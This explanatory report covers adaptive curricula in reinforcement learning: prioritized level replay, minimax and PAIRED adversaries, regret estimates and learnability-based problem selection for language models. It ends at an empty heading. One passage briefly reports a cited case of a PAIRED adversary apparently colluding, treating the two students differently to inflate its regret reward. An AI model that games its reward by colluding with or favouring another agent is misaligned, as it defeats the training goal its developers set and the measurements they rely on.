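# Rule-driven curricula and learned task adversaries: can a learner tell them apart, and does either have goals?

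## What is an adaptive task source, and what is being asked about it?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more of them. In much current research, a separate process called an adaptive task source picks the program's practice tasks and changes its picks as the program improves. Some adaptive task sources, such as prioritized level replay, use a fixed formula to score tasks the program has already attempted, then bring back the high-scoring ones. Others, such as the adversary in the PAIRED method, are neural networks that build new tasks and receive a reward for what they build.

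Researchers describe rule-driven curricula and learned task adversaries in much the same words, writing of teachers, adversaries and the objectives that a teacher maximises. It is not obvious that a learner could tell which kind of source is setting its tasks, or that talk of objectives is more than shorthand in either case.

### The student and its errors

The student is the program being trained. Its policy maps what it observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An episode is one attempt at a task, and the return is the sum of the rewards from an episode. Later rewards are usually given less weight. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return is $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

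Many students also learn a value estimate, $V(s)$, which is a running guess at the return still to come from situation $s$ under the current policy. After each step the student can check one guess against the next. The result of the check is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose a student in a maze corridor expects a return of 0.5. It turns a corner, sees the goal, and now expects 0.8. With no reward for the step and no discounting, the temporal-difference error is +0.3, meaning that things are going better than the student predicted. Sutton, who published the first formal results on these methods in 1988, contrasted them with conventional prediction learning, in which the learner corrects itself using the difference between its prediction and the final outcome. A temporal-difference learner does not have to wait for that outcome. Without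 discounting, the errors over a whole episode sum to the return the student got minus the return it expected at the start, because the predictions in between cancel.

That is why the error is useful for choosing tasks. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) treats large errors on a task as a sign that the student still has something to learn there, and uses them to choose which tasks the student should see again.

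### Levels and free parameters

A level is one fully specified training task. In a maze level, for example, the walls, the start and the goal are all in place. Levels come from an underspecified environment, a concept introduced by Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The developer fixes how the student moves, what it can see and what earns a reward, and leaves some parameters free. In their maze, these are the positions of the start, the goal and the obstacles. Formally, an underspecified environment is a partially observable Markov decision process (the standard model of an agent acting on incomplete information) with an added set $\Theta$ of parameter settings that affect how the world changes from step to step.

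The parameters can describe more than a static layout. Dennis and colleagues also consider a simulated robot where the free parameters are extra forces, chosen anew at every time step. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) define a level as an executable Python program that sets a game's map, combat rules and goal.

The task source is whatever fills in the free parameters. Dennis and colleagues write it as a function $\Lambda$ from the student's policy to a probability distribution over parameter settings. A random number generator and a trained neural network both fit this definition, because it specifies only which distribution each policy gets, not the mechanism that produces it.

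Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, give a version that unfolds over time. At iteration $k$ the source has a distribution $p_k$ over levels, and an update rule $\mathcal{C}$ turns it into the next one:

$$p_{k+1} = \mathcal{C}(p_k, \mathcal{H}_{k+1})$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the training history (returns, estimated success rates, replay statistics). Two students under the same fixed rule can get quite different curricula because they produce different histories. The paper states that a curriculum "need not itself be a learned agent"; level generation, scoring, replay or evolutionary search can also serve as the curriculum.

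### Regret

Most of the sources at issue here aim, at least on paper, at levels where the student has high regret. Regret is the best return any policy could achieve on a level minus the return the student gets there. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the same definition as

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta)$$

where $\pi$ is the student's policy, $\theta$ the level, and $V(\pi,\theta)$ the expected return of that policy on that level.

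In one example maze, reaching the goal adds 1 to the return, each step subtracts 0.02, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. If the shortest route takes 10 steps, the best possible return is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A student that takes 35 steps to reach the goal gets 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so its regret is 0.5. A student that never reaches it gets −1.0, so its regret is 1.8. If walls close off the goal, every policy gets −1.0, including the student's, so the regret is zero.

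| Maze | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret | Student's return with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reachable, student arrives in 35 steps | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Goal reachable, student never arrives | 0.8 | −1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Goal walled off | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The student does equally badly in the last two mazes. Only regret separates them, because only regret takes account of what was possible.

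Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible result on each level. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) points out that the best policy for each level is typically unknown, so exact regret generally can't be calculated and working systems use estimates. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that the approximations in use fail to identify challenging levels.

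"Regret" also has another meaning in related work. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) compares a learner's results over many episodes with those it would have had by playing the best fixed policy throughout, taking into account how the opponent would have responded to that policy. The regret in the table is instead defined for one policy on one level.

### Drawing at random, and rewarding failure

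The simplest source is domain randomization, which draws levels at random without regard to the student. In mazes, blocks scattered uniformly seldom line up into walls, so the student rarely practises on anything with much structure. Domain randomization is also the baseline for what "adaptive" means, because its $p_k$ never changes. The student's experience still changes, because a better policy reaches parts of the mazes it never used to reach. Obando-Ceron and colleagues distinguish this shift from any shift in the levels themselves. A student whose experience becomes more varied therefore cannot conclude from this alone that anything is responding to it.

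The minimax adversary is at the other extreme. Its reward is the student's return with the sign reversed, as in the last column of the table, so it is rewarded when the student fails. A hard maze and an impossible one earn it the same reward at first, but the reward for the hard maze drops if the student learns to solve it. The maze with the walled-off goal always earns 1.0. Training on this reward therefore drifts towards levels that nobody can solve.

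Dennis and colleagues trained minimax adversaries that built mazes with unreachable goals. When students were tested on two difficult hand-designed mazes they had never seen, those trained with a minimax adversary solved 10% of trials on one and none on the other, while those trained with domain randomization solved none on either. In a second experiment, an adversary applied extra torques to the joints of a simulated one-legged hopper. The experimenters raised the adversary's maximum strength from a tenth of the hopper's to equal strength over 300 iterations. Once the adversary reached full strength, the hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

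These 2020 results came from small networks, but later evidence suggests that the drift came from the score rather than from how those particular adversaries trained. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) took methods that refine a buffer of levels using a regret estimate, and replaced that estimate with the negative of the student's average return. This one change to the scoring rule was enough to fill most of the buffer with unsolvable levels in one environment. Training failed, probably because the student met levels on which it never received any reward and so had nothing to learn from, though this is the paper's own hypothesis. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies the same reasoning to cooperation with unfamiliar partners, observing that a worst-case choice of scenarios could settle on ones where every policy does terribly, while a regret-maximising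 choice ignores them.

Dennis and colleagues connect these methods to older work on decisions under ignorance. The developer does not know which mazes the student will eventually face. Domain randomization corresponds to treating all of them as equally likely (Laplace's principle of insufficient reason), the minimax adversary to preparing for the worst outcome (Wald's maximin), and PAIRED to minimising the worst regret (Savage).

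### Four properties that come apart

"Adaptive" can mean several things, and people tend to confuse them when arguing about goals. A task source may react to the student, compute scores for levels, select levels because their scores are high, or have learned to select them that way through training that rewarded it for high scores.

A task source can react to the student without having a score. For example, a rule can add a wall whenever the student reaches the goal and remove one whenever it fails. The paper on policy regret defines an adaptive adversary just as generally, as a fixed map from the learner's last $m$ policies to a response, and doesn't require the adversary to have a score or be trained. Once the learner has kept the same policy for $m$ episodes, the response stays the same too.

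Researchers can compute a score without using it to choose levels. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also calculate the usual replay scores for students under domain randomization, but only as diagnostics, and the scores don't affect which levels the random generator draws.

Prioritized level replay acts on its scores, but it did not learn to do so. Jiang and colleagues describe its sampling distribution as nonparametric, meaning it has no weights to train. The scores change as the student plays, but the formula that turns them into choices stays the same throughout training.

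A network can be trained against a student without observing it, though training is the property most likely to make people assume the others. The maze-building networks of Dennis and colleagues, including the minimax ones, place objects one at a time, and their only input at each step is the unfinished maze, the time step and a random vector. They don't calculate the student's return or regret either. The training procedure does that afterwards and adjusts the network's weights accordingly. The network reacts to the student only through these adjustments, so if its weights were frozen, it would produce the same distribution of mazes however much the student improved. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that PAIRED's teacher is slow to follow changes in the student for this reason, whereas replay can switch levels quickly.

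These generalizations do not hold for every trained source. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) give their teacher a representation of the student's policy, so the teacher can respond to the student without a weight update. The system of Mitsides and colleagues fits neither category. It uses a score to pick an existing level that the student solves some but not all of the time, then prompts a pre-trained language model with the student's success rates to write a variation on that level. The language model has been trained, but the method does not train it on a reward for the levels it writes. Mitsides and colleagues still report "teacher-like" strategies, such as removing resources that had made a level easier.

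### The two questions

This report compares two kinds of adaptive task source. A rule-driven source adapts through a fixed scoring formula and has no trained parameters of its own, while a learned adversary is a trained policy that earns a reward for the levels it produces. Can the student tell which one it faces, from the levels it gets or from how they change when the student behaves differently? And is it right to treat either source as an agent, meaning something that has goals and acts on them?

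The formal vocabulary does not settle whether a task source is an agent. Following a common convention, Samvelyan describes even domain randomization with a teacher's utility function, which assigns every level the same constant, and nobody concludes from this that a random number generator has goals. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes the usual game between student and adversary, then argues for treating it as a min-max optimisation over two sets of parameters. People disagree about what would settle the question. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent in order to predict it, and for him the answer depends largely on whether the predictions are accurate. Others look at how the system works inside and how it came to be that way.

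A student that can tell the two sources apart may only be detecting a difference in speed or style between two mechanisms that both lack goals. An agent may also send exactly the levels that the other source would have sent, in which case the student could not tell them apart.

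## How does prioritized level replay choose the next task?

Prioritized level replay is a rule fully specified by a few short formulas. Jiang and colleagues designed it for simulators that always return the same level for a given identifier, usually a random seed. The rule works with these identifiers and has no information about where a level's walls are or how many rooms it has. For each level the student has played, it stores a score from the latest episode and the time of that episode. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, calls this kind of source a curator because it selects among existing levels, whereas a generator designs new ones.

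### A new level or an old one

At the start of each episode, the algorithm chooses at random whether the student will play an unseen level or replay an old one. With a finite training set, the probability of a replay is the fraction of the set that the student has already seen. If it has seen 50 of 200 levels, the chance of a replay is one in four. The student takes about 1,200 episodes on average to see all 200, and every episode after that is a replay. The student trains on both new and replayed levels, but a later, more robust variant trains it only on the replayed ones.

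When the supply of levels is unlimited, developers set the replay probability by hand. Jiang and colleagues used 0.5 in one maze environment and 0.95 in another. In this setting, the algorithm stores levels in a buffer of limited size. Once the buffer is full, the algorithm adds a new level only if its score is higher than that of the stored level least likely to be replayed.

### The score

The score measures how wrong the student's value estimates were during its latest episode on the level. For an episode of $T$ steps it is

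$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\,\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k\right|$$

where $\delta_k$ is the temporal-difference error at step $k$. The inner sum is the generalized advantage estimate, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. It adds up the errors from step $t$ to the end of the episode and shrinks each one by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ for every step of distance. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how far ahead the sum effectively reaches. At $\lambda = 0$ only the error at step $t$ counts. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum equals the discounted return that the student actually got from step $t$ onwards, minus the return it had predicted. Jiang and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, so an error 20 steps ahead still counts for about 35% of its size.

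For example, a three-step episode might have errors of 0.2, −0.4 and 0.4, with $\gamma\lambda$ set to 0.5 to keep the arithmetic easy. Working backwards, the advantage estimates are 0.4 at the last step, −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2 at the second, and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 at the first. The score is their average magnitude, 0.23. Jiang and colleagues use the absolute value, which gives good and bad surprises equal weight. Without it, the average would be only 0.1, because the two kinds would partly cancel.

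The score also takes little extra computation. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the training algorithm they used, the magnitude of the advantage estimate at each step equals the gap between the student's value estimate and that estimate's target, which training computes anyway.

### From scores to probabilities

Scores affect the choice only through their order. The algorithm ranks all the seen levels, with the highest score at rank 1, and gives level $i$ the probability

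$$P_S(i) = \frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}}$$

The temperature $\beta$ controls how steeply the probability falls with rank. Lowering $\beta$ concentrates the probability on the top-ranked levels instead of spreading it over many.

Scores also go out of date. Each one describes the student as it was when it last played that level, and the student has been changing ever since. The algorithm therefore computes a second distribution from each level's staleness, which is the number of episodes since the student last played it:

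$$P_C(i) = \frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

Here $c$ is the total number of episodes so far and $C_i$ is the level's timestamp. The replay distribution mixes the two, with a weight $\rho$ between 0 and 1 on staleness:

$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C$$

Suppose the student has seen four levels and $\rho$ is 0.1. The table gives the replay probabilities for two temperatures.

| Rank by score | Episodes since last play | Score part, β = 1 | Staleness part | Replay probability, β = 1 | Replay probability, β = 0.1 |
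|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.904 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.035 |

At $\beta = 1$ the levels share the probability fairly evenly. The third level, for instance, gets 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.194. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so the weights become 1, 1/1,024, 1/59,049 and 1/1,048,576, and the top level gets 99.9% of the score part. The probabilities of the other three levels then depend almost entirely on staleness, so the second-ranked level is the least likely of the four.

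Jiang and colleagues used the sharp setting, $\beta = 0.1$, in all their main experiments, with $\rho = 0.1$ on the Procgen games and $\rho = 0.3$ on the MiniGrid games. This $\beta$ was the lowest of the five temperatures they searched, though they also found smaller gains at $\beta = 0.5$ with $\rho = 0.3$. Even with 200 training levels, the top level still takes 99.9% of the score part at $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 17% at $\beta = 1$. So on Procgen, the rule replays the highest-scoring level about nine times in ten, and otherwise picks a level with probability proportional to how long the student has gone without it.

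The rule does not get stuck on one level, because each replay overwrites that level's score. Once the student's predictions on that level improve, its score drops and another level ranks first. Always taking the top-scoring level tended to do worse in the same paper, which is a little surprising because in theory the two rules differ in only about one score-based draw in a thousand.

Staleness was essential on Procgen, where replaying levels by score alone did considerably worse than drawing them uniformly. Replaying them by staleness alone also did considerably worse than uniform drawing. Score alone probably failed because a level with a low score would almost never be replayed, however much the student had changed since last playing it.

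### Why harder levels come later

These formulas contain no term for difficulty, but Jiang and colleagues expected the rule to produce a curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks, at least when rewards are sparse and the student gets no reward until it succeeds. They call their argument the value correction hypothesis.

If a maze is far beyond the student's ability, the student fails every time, its value estimate comes to predict failure, and the errors are small. The errors are also small in a maze it has mastered, because it predicts success and succeeds. In a maze it has only begun to solve, its returns keep changing as it improves and the value estimate lags behind, so the errors stay large until it solves the maze reliably.

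A simplified calculation gives the same shape even without the lag. Let success earn 1 and failure 0, and suppose the student succeeds with probability $p$ and correctly predicts a return of $p$ at the start. Success is then a surprise of $1-p$ and failure a surprise of $p$, so the average size of the surprise is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is zero when the student always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.5 when the student succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 5%, it is below 0.1.

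As the student practises mazes at the edge of its ability, its errors on them shrink. Some of what it learns carries over to harder mazes, and its first successes on them raise their scores because it had predicted failure. But these scores can rise only if the student replays the harder mazes, and while the scores are low, it does so mostly because of the staleness term.

Jiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds whose levels come in distinct grades of difficulty. In one environment, the student crosses one to four rooms to reach a goal. In another, it must find a key and unlock a door, and in harder levels a box hides the key or a ball blocks the door. The training sets held roughly 1,000 levels of each grade. The rule had no access to the grades, but the experimenters tracked how the replay probability was spread over them. The probability shifted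 from easier to harder levels as training went on, and two further sets of runs showed the same pattern. On the hardest environment, however, the rule produced no useful curriculum for about the first 4,000 updates.

In that environment, students trained with replay on 6,000 levels did better on test levels than students trained on levels drawn uniformly from the full set of about 4 billion. Averaged over the MiniGrid environments, test returns were 24% higher with replay than with uniform sampling, but final returns in the room-crossing environment were almost identical (0.81 against 0.80). Each comparison is based on three or four runs. The experiments show that the difficulty of the replayed levels rises, as hypothesized, but they provide less direct evidence that value errors peak where predicted.

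### The Procgen results

The larger experiment of 2021 used Procgen, a suite of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels. For each game, students trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then played unseen levels. Jiang and colleagues ran each method ten times per game. Replay significantly improved test performance or learning speed on 10 of the 16 games, and its test return exceeded that of uniform sampling by an average of 28% per game.

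The gains varied widely between games. Test return nearly tripled in BigFish, from 3.7 to 10.9, but stayed at 5.5 in Maze. The average gain over the 15 games other than BigFish was about 17%. In two games, replay did not help on unseen levels and also slowed learning on the training levels.

Replay combined well with other methods. The leading method of the time, which altered the images the student saw, improved results by 30% alone and by 76% with replay. In a harder version of the benchmark, with 500 training levels and 200 million steps, replay alone improved results by 35%.

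The choice of score also affected the results. Scores based on how uncertain the student's choice of action was helped in some games and hurt in others. An older curriculum method, which favours levels where recent returns are changing fastest, improved the average by only 3%.

### Replay rules in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the 2021 rule, often inside other systems. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) apply it where there is no simulator to reset. They first train a world model, a neural network that predicts the next image of a game from recent images and actions, on a million recorded steps per game. The student then practises entirely inside the model's predictions. A level is a starting image and a number of steps to play from it. Half the time the student gets a random level, and half the time it replays an earlier one. The score counts only positive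 temporal-difference errors, which occur when things go better than the student predicted.

On seven Procgen games, students trained this way got test returns 16% to 41% higher than students who trained in the same world model on random starting points and lengths. This comparison isolates the effect of the replay rule, but it used only three runs per game. In CoinRun, the rule began to favour longer imagined episodes after about 4 million of the 5 million training steps, although no one had programmed it to do so.

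*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* keeps a similar score but arranges its levels in a graph, where each step makes the level harder, for example by adding an obstacle. The method first follows random paths through the graph, moving on when the student's average return passes a threshold. Later it gives the student more practice on levels with high scores and opens several paths onward from levels the student has solved. The rise in difficulty is therefore partly built in, whereas in the 2021 rule it comes only from the student's errors.

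### Choosing problems for language models

Much recent work on rule-driven selection concerns language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions. The model is the student and each problem is a level. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), reinforces attempts that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the average, so the problem contributes nothing to training.

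Developers have a strong reason to avoid such problems because generating attempts is their main expense. According to *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), practitioners routinely discard tasks that models always pass or always fail. The simplest method is to filter tasks once, before training. For its reasoning model *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI sampled 16 solutions to each problem and dropped the problems that the sampling model never solved or solved too often. It then repeated the process because one pass with its initial, weaker model would not have been enough.

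Filtering tasks by difficulty may matter more than the exact cut-offs. *QUBRIC* (2026) kept problems with a pass rate between 20% and 50%. Removing the filter lowered performance on a set of hard prompts by 6.8 percentage points, while switching to two other bands lowered it by 0.9 and 1.3 points. On another benchmark, both of those bands did slightly better than the default.

A filter applied once is not an adaptive source, because it does not respond to the student during training. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) likewise computes a learnability score for each task and uses it as a fixed weight, which can become outdated as the student improves. *MATCH* (2026) criticizes an earlier method because its thresholds stayed constant during training, so the problems it selected became less informative. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) addresses this by filtering again between major training stages,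 using the current model each time to remove problems that have become easy. In one stage, it also uses an online scheduler on tasks with adjustable difficulty. *RLVE* (2025) describes such tasks, each with a difficulty number that a designer has tied to the content. In a sorting task, for example, a higher number means a longer list.

Other rules recompute a score throughout training. The most common score is learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the problem. It is half the average surprise in the maze calculation above, so it peaks in the same place. Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, derives it from the training algorithm. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $1-p$ and each incorrect one an advantage of $-p$. Since a share $p$ of the attempts is correct, the mean squared advantage is

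$$p\,(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p(1-p)$$

With eight attempts, a problem scores 0.25 if four are correct, 0.1875 if two or six are, and zero if none or all are.

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) give a further argument for this score in *LILO*. Under certain assumptions, the improvement from one training step is at most proportional to learnability. Problems with low learnability therefore cannot help much, though this limit does not guarantee that problems with high learnability will. The limit no longer depends on learnability in the standard version of GRPO, which divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group.

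Their method draws four times as many questions as it needs, has the model attempt each one eight times, and trains on the questions with the highest learnability. Across five combinations of algorithm and dataset, it matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps, and its final accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 points higher. The extra attempts make each step slower. In one setting, a step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so training that needed 2.5 times fewer steps finished about twice as fast.

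Foster and colleagues measure every score immediately before using it, so their scores have little time to go stale. Fatemi stores scores from earlier training, which avoids most of the extra attempts but requires something like the staleness term. A problem the model has never solved scores zero and would otherwise stay at the bottom of the list forever. Fatemi therefore moves such problems to one pool and fully solved problems to another, and retests a few from each every ten steps, starting with those that have waited longest. One training batch in eight is drawn uniformly at random. In a small test with 1,000 mathematics problems and 250 training steps, the method beat uniform sampling at almost every point. Fatemi presents this as a proof of concept.

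Stored scores become outdated in larger collections, because the model returns to each problem less often. *FADE* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) considers 100,000 problems and batches of 256, so the model sees any one problem only every several hundred steps. In the paper's training run, the overall level of pass rates was only weakly related to its earlier values within about 100 steps, while the order of problems by difficulty lasted much longer. *FADE* therefore estimates the two separately, using a slowly changing difficulty for each problem and 32 skill values for the model that are updated with every batch. When the model gets better at a skill, the predicted pass rate rises for all problems that need that skill, including ones the model has never tried.

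Their selection score starts from the chance that a group of $G$ attempts will contain both successes and failures:

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight attempts, this probability is 99% at a success rate of one half, 57% at one in ten, and 8% at one in a hundred. The score adds a bonus for problems whose pass rate is uncertain.

Better task selection helps little when the student fails nearly every task. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) compares two models on 1,024 of the hardest problems in a collection of visual Sudoku puzzles. One model had first trained on two easier groups of puzzles. Quadrupling the attempts per problem reduced the share of uninformative sets of attempts by 21.3 percentage points for that model, but by only 0.5 points for the other. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar shift over three rounds of training, with some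 attempts beginning to succeed on problems that had been out of reach.

The method of Duncun and colleagues also fits the definition of a rule-driven source only loosely, because its parameters adjust to data throughout training, while prioritized level replay uses a fixed formula. But the parameters adjust to predict whether the student will pass, and no reward depends on which problems the method selects.

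## How does a PAIRED adversary choose the next task?

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) rewards the task source for the levels it produces. Dennis and colleagues introduced the method in the same 2020 paper that defined underspecified environments. PAIRED trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the student agent that the developer wants to end up with. The antagonist is a second student that trains on the same levels, and the adversary builds those levels.

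The antagonist's return stands in for the best possible return, which is unknown on a newly built maze. If the antagonist reaches the goal, the maze is solvable, and the protagonist could have done at least as well.

### The training loop

One round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each make several attempts at it.
3. The algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret from their returns.
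4. All three networks update their weights. The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives the same number with its sign reversed.

The estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return:

$$\widehat{\text{Regret}} = \max_i U(\tau_i^A) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} U(\tau_j^P)$$

Here $\tau_i^A$ and $\tau_j^P$ are single attempts by the antagonist and the protagonist, and $U$ is the return from an attempt. Dennis and colleagues found that this version gave a less noisy reward than comparing one attempt by each.

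Comparing a best result with an average also has a side effect. Suppose that success earns 1 and failure 0, that the antagonist makes two attempts, and that the students are equally good, each succeeding with probability $p$. At least one of the antagonist's attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^2$, so the expected estimate is

$$1-(1-p)^2-p = p(1-p)$$

This is the learnability score that many selection rules for language models use. The adversary can therefore earn a reward from a maze even when the two students are equally good at it, as long as both solve it only some of the time.

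In the experiments that measured how complex the mazes became, the students trained on the ordinary maze reward because they learned better from it than from regret. Dennis and colleagues suspect that regret was too noisy, because it depends on another agent whose performance varies and which the student cannot observe. For the transfer tests, the best settings trained the students on regret. The adversary trained on regret in both cases, with negative values set to zero.

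### Building a maze one object at a time

The maze is a grid of 15 by 15 tiles with a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 tiles free. At each step the adversary picks one of the 169. Its first choice sets where the student starts, and its second sets the goal. If it picks the same tile for both, the program moves the goal to a random place. Each of the next 50 choices places a piece of wall, or does nothing if the tile is occupied, so the adversary can build mazes with fewer than 50 pieces.

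The adversary observes the unfinished maze and the step number, but not the student. It also gets 50 random numbers at the start of each maze, which let the same weights produce many different mazes. In the simulated hopper experiment, the adversary chose its torques using only the time step as input.

Everything the adversary has learned about the student is therefore in its weights. After the students have played a maze, the adversary gets one reward for all 52 of its choices. The training algorithm, PPO, makes those choices more likely if the reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. The expected reward comes from a second network with the same design, which learns to predict the finished maze's regret from the unfinished maze. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, point out that this is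 a hard learning problem. The reward arrives only when the maze is complete, so it gives little indication of which placements mattered, and the students keep changing.

Prioritized level replay reacts faster than a PAIRED adversary, but more narrowly. Suppose a student learns to navigate long corridors. When it next plays a maze with one, that maze's score can drop before the next draw, but the scores of other corridor mazes stay high until the student plays those too. A PAIRED adversary may keep building corridors for many updates, because each update changes its weights only a little. When its behavior does change, the change affects every corridor maze it might build, including mazes no student has played.

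The actions available to the adversary also affect whether it can learn at all. Dennis and colleagues tried a version that moved across the grid tile by tile and chose whether to place the student, the goal, a wall or nothing. The students ended up solving mazes whose shortest routes averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the adopted version. The researchers explain that an untrained adversary of this kind mostly builds impossible mazes, so both students fail, the regret is zero, and none of the three networks has anything to learn from.

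The regret estimate makes sense only if both students face the same level. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 paper that discusses PAIRED as a case of collusion, describes an adversary that appeared to distinguish between the two students, applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. The published hopper experiment rules this out by giving both students the same torques, so the episode presumably comes from a different set-up.

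### Why the easiest failure pays most

The adversary's reward is highest for the easiest level that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves. This follows from a bonus for speed in the maze reward. A student that reaches the goal at step $M$ of an episode lasting at most $T$ steps gets

$$R = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{M}{T}$$

and a student that never reaches it gets nothing. With $T = 250$, four mazes might give these results:

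| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both students arrive in 10 steps | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0 |
| Antagonist arrives in 25 steps, protagonist never | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Antagonist arrives in 150 steps, protagonist never | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Neither arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The protagonist fails the last three mazes equally badly, but the adversary gets twice as much reward for the maze with a 25-step solution as for the one with a 150-step solution. Once the protagonist can also solve the shorter maze in 25 steps, the adversary gets no reward for it, and the 150-step maze gives the highest reward. If this continues, the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves. Dennis and colleagues compare the result to the "zone of proximal development", a term from educational psychology for tasks just beyond what a learner can do alone.

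This works only if there is a speed bonus and the antagonist outperforms the protagonist on at least one maze. Without the bonus, both of the mazes that only the antagonist solves would earn 1, so the adversary's reward wouldn't favor the easier one. The antagonist has to be ahead because a solvable maze that neither student can solve yet earns zero, the same as an impossible one.

### The equilibrium theorem

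Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist plays a minimax regret policy, one whose worst regret over all levels is as low as possible, if training reaches a point that meets two conditions. The three networks must be in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none can do better by changing its own strategy alone. The antagonist and the adversary must also jointly play a best response to the protagonist, meaning that they could not raise the regret even by changing together.

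The proof treats the antagonist and the adversary as a single player that gains exactly what the protagonist loses. This makes the game two-player and zero-sum, so the standard minimax theorem applies.

An example from the paper shows why a developer might want such a policy. It compares six policies on five levels, where a score of 75 or more counts as a success. One policy scores 75 on every level. Each of the other five scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, and each fails on a different level. If all levels are equally likely, these five policies average 80 and the steady policy averages 75, so training for the highest average produces a policy that fails on one level. The steady policy's worst regret is 25 and each of the others' is 100, so minimax regret selects the steady policy, which succeeds on every level.

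Without the assumption about joint play, the networks can settle on a much worse outcome. Suppose some mazes contain locked doors that neither student can open, both students are perfect on all other mazes, and the adversary builds only mazes without locked doors. The adversary would gain nothing by adding a locked door, since both students would fail. The antagonist would gain nothing by learning to open locked doors, since it never encounters one. No network can improve its reward by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the protagonist fails every maze with a locked door. The antagonist and the adversary could produce high regret if they changed together.

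Without the joint assumption, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could copy the antagonist, so regret at equilibrium cannot be above zero. The adversary has chosen the level with the most regret, so regret cannot be above zero on any other level either. This holds in the door example, but only because both students are equally helpless.

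The PAIRED paper also reports results for two variants in which the adversary is not paired with a fixed antagonist. In one, two students play each maze, and whichever does better counts as the antagonist. The other uses populations of students and adversaries. Students from both variants solved some of the difficult test mazes but did worse than students from the original method. This fits the theory, although the variants also differ from the original in other ways.

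The theorem applies to networks that have already reached equilibrium. It does not guarantee that training will reach one, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge. It also does not describe the levels the student will see during training. Mediratta and colleagues report that PAIRED tends to do worse in practice than its theory suggests, partly because the adversary can settle on a narrow set of levels.

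### The original transfer results

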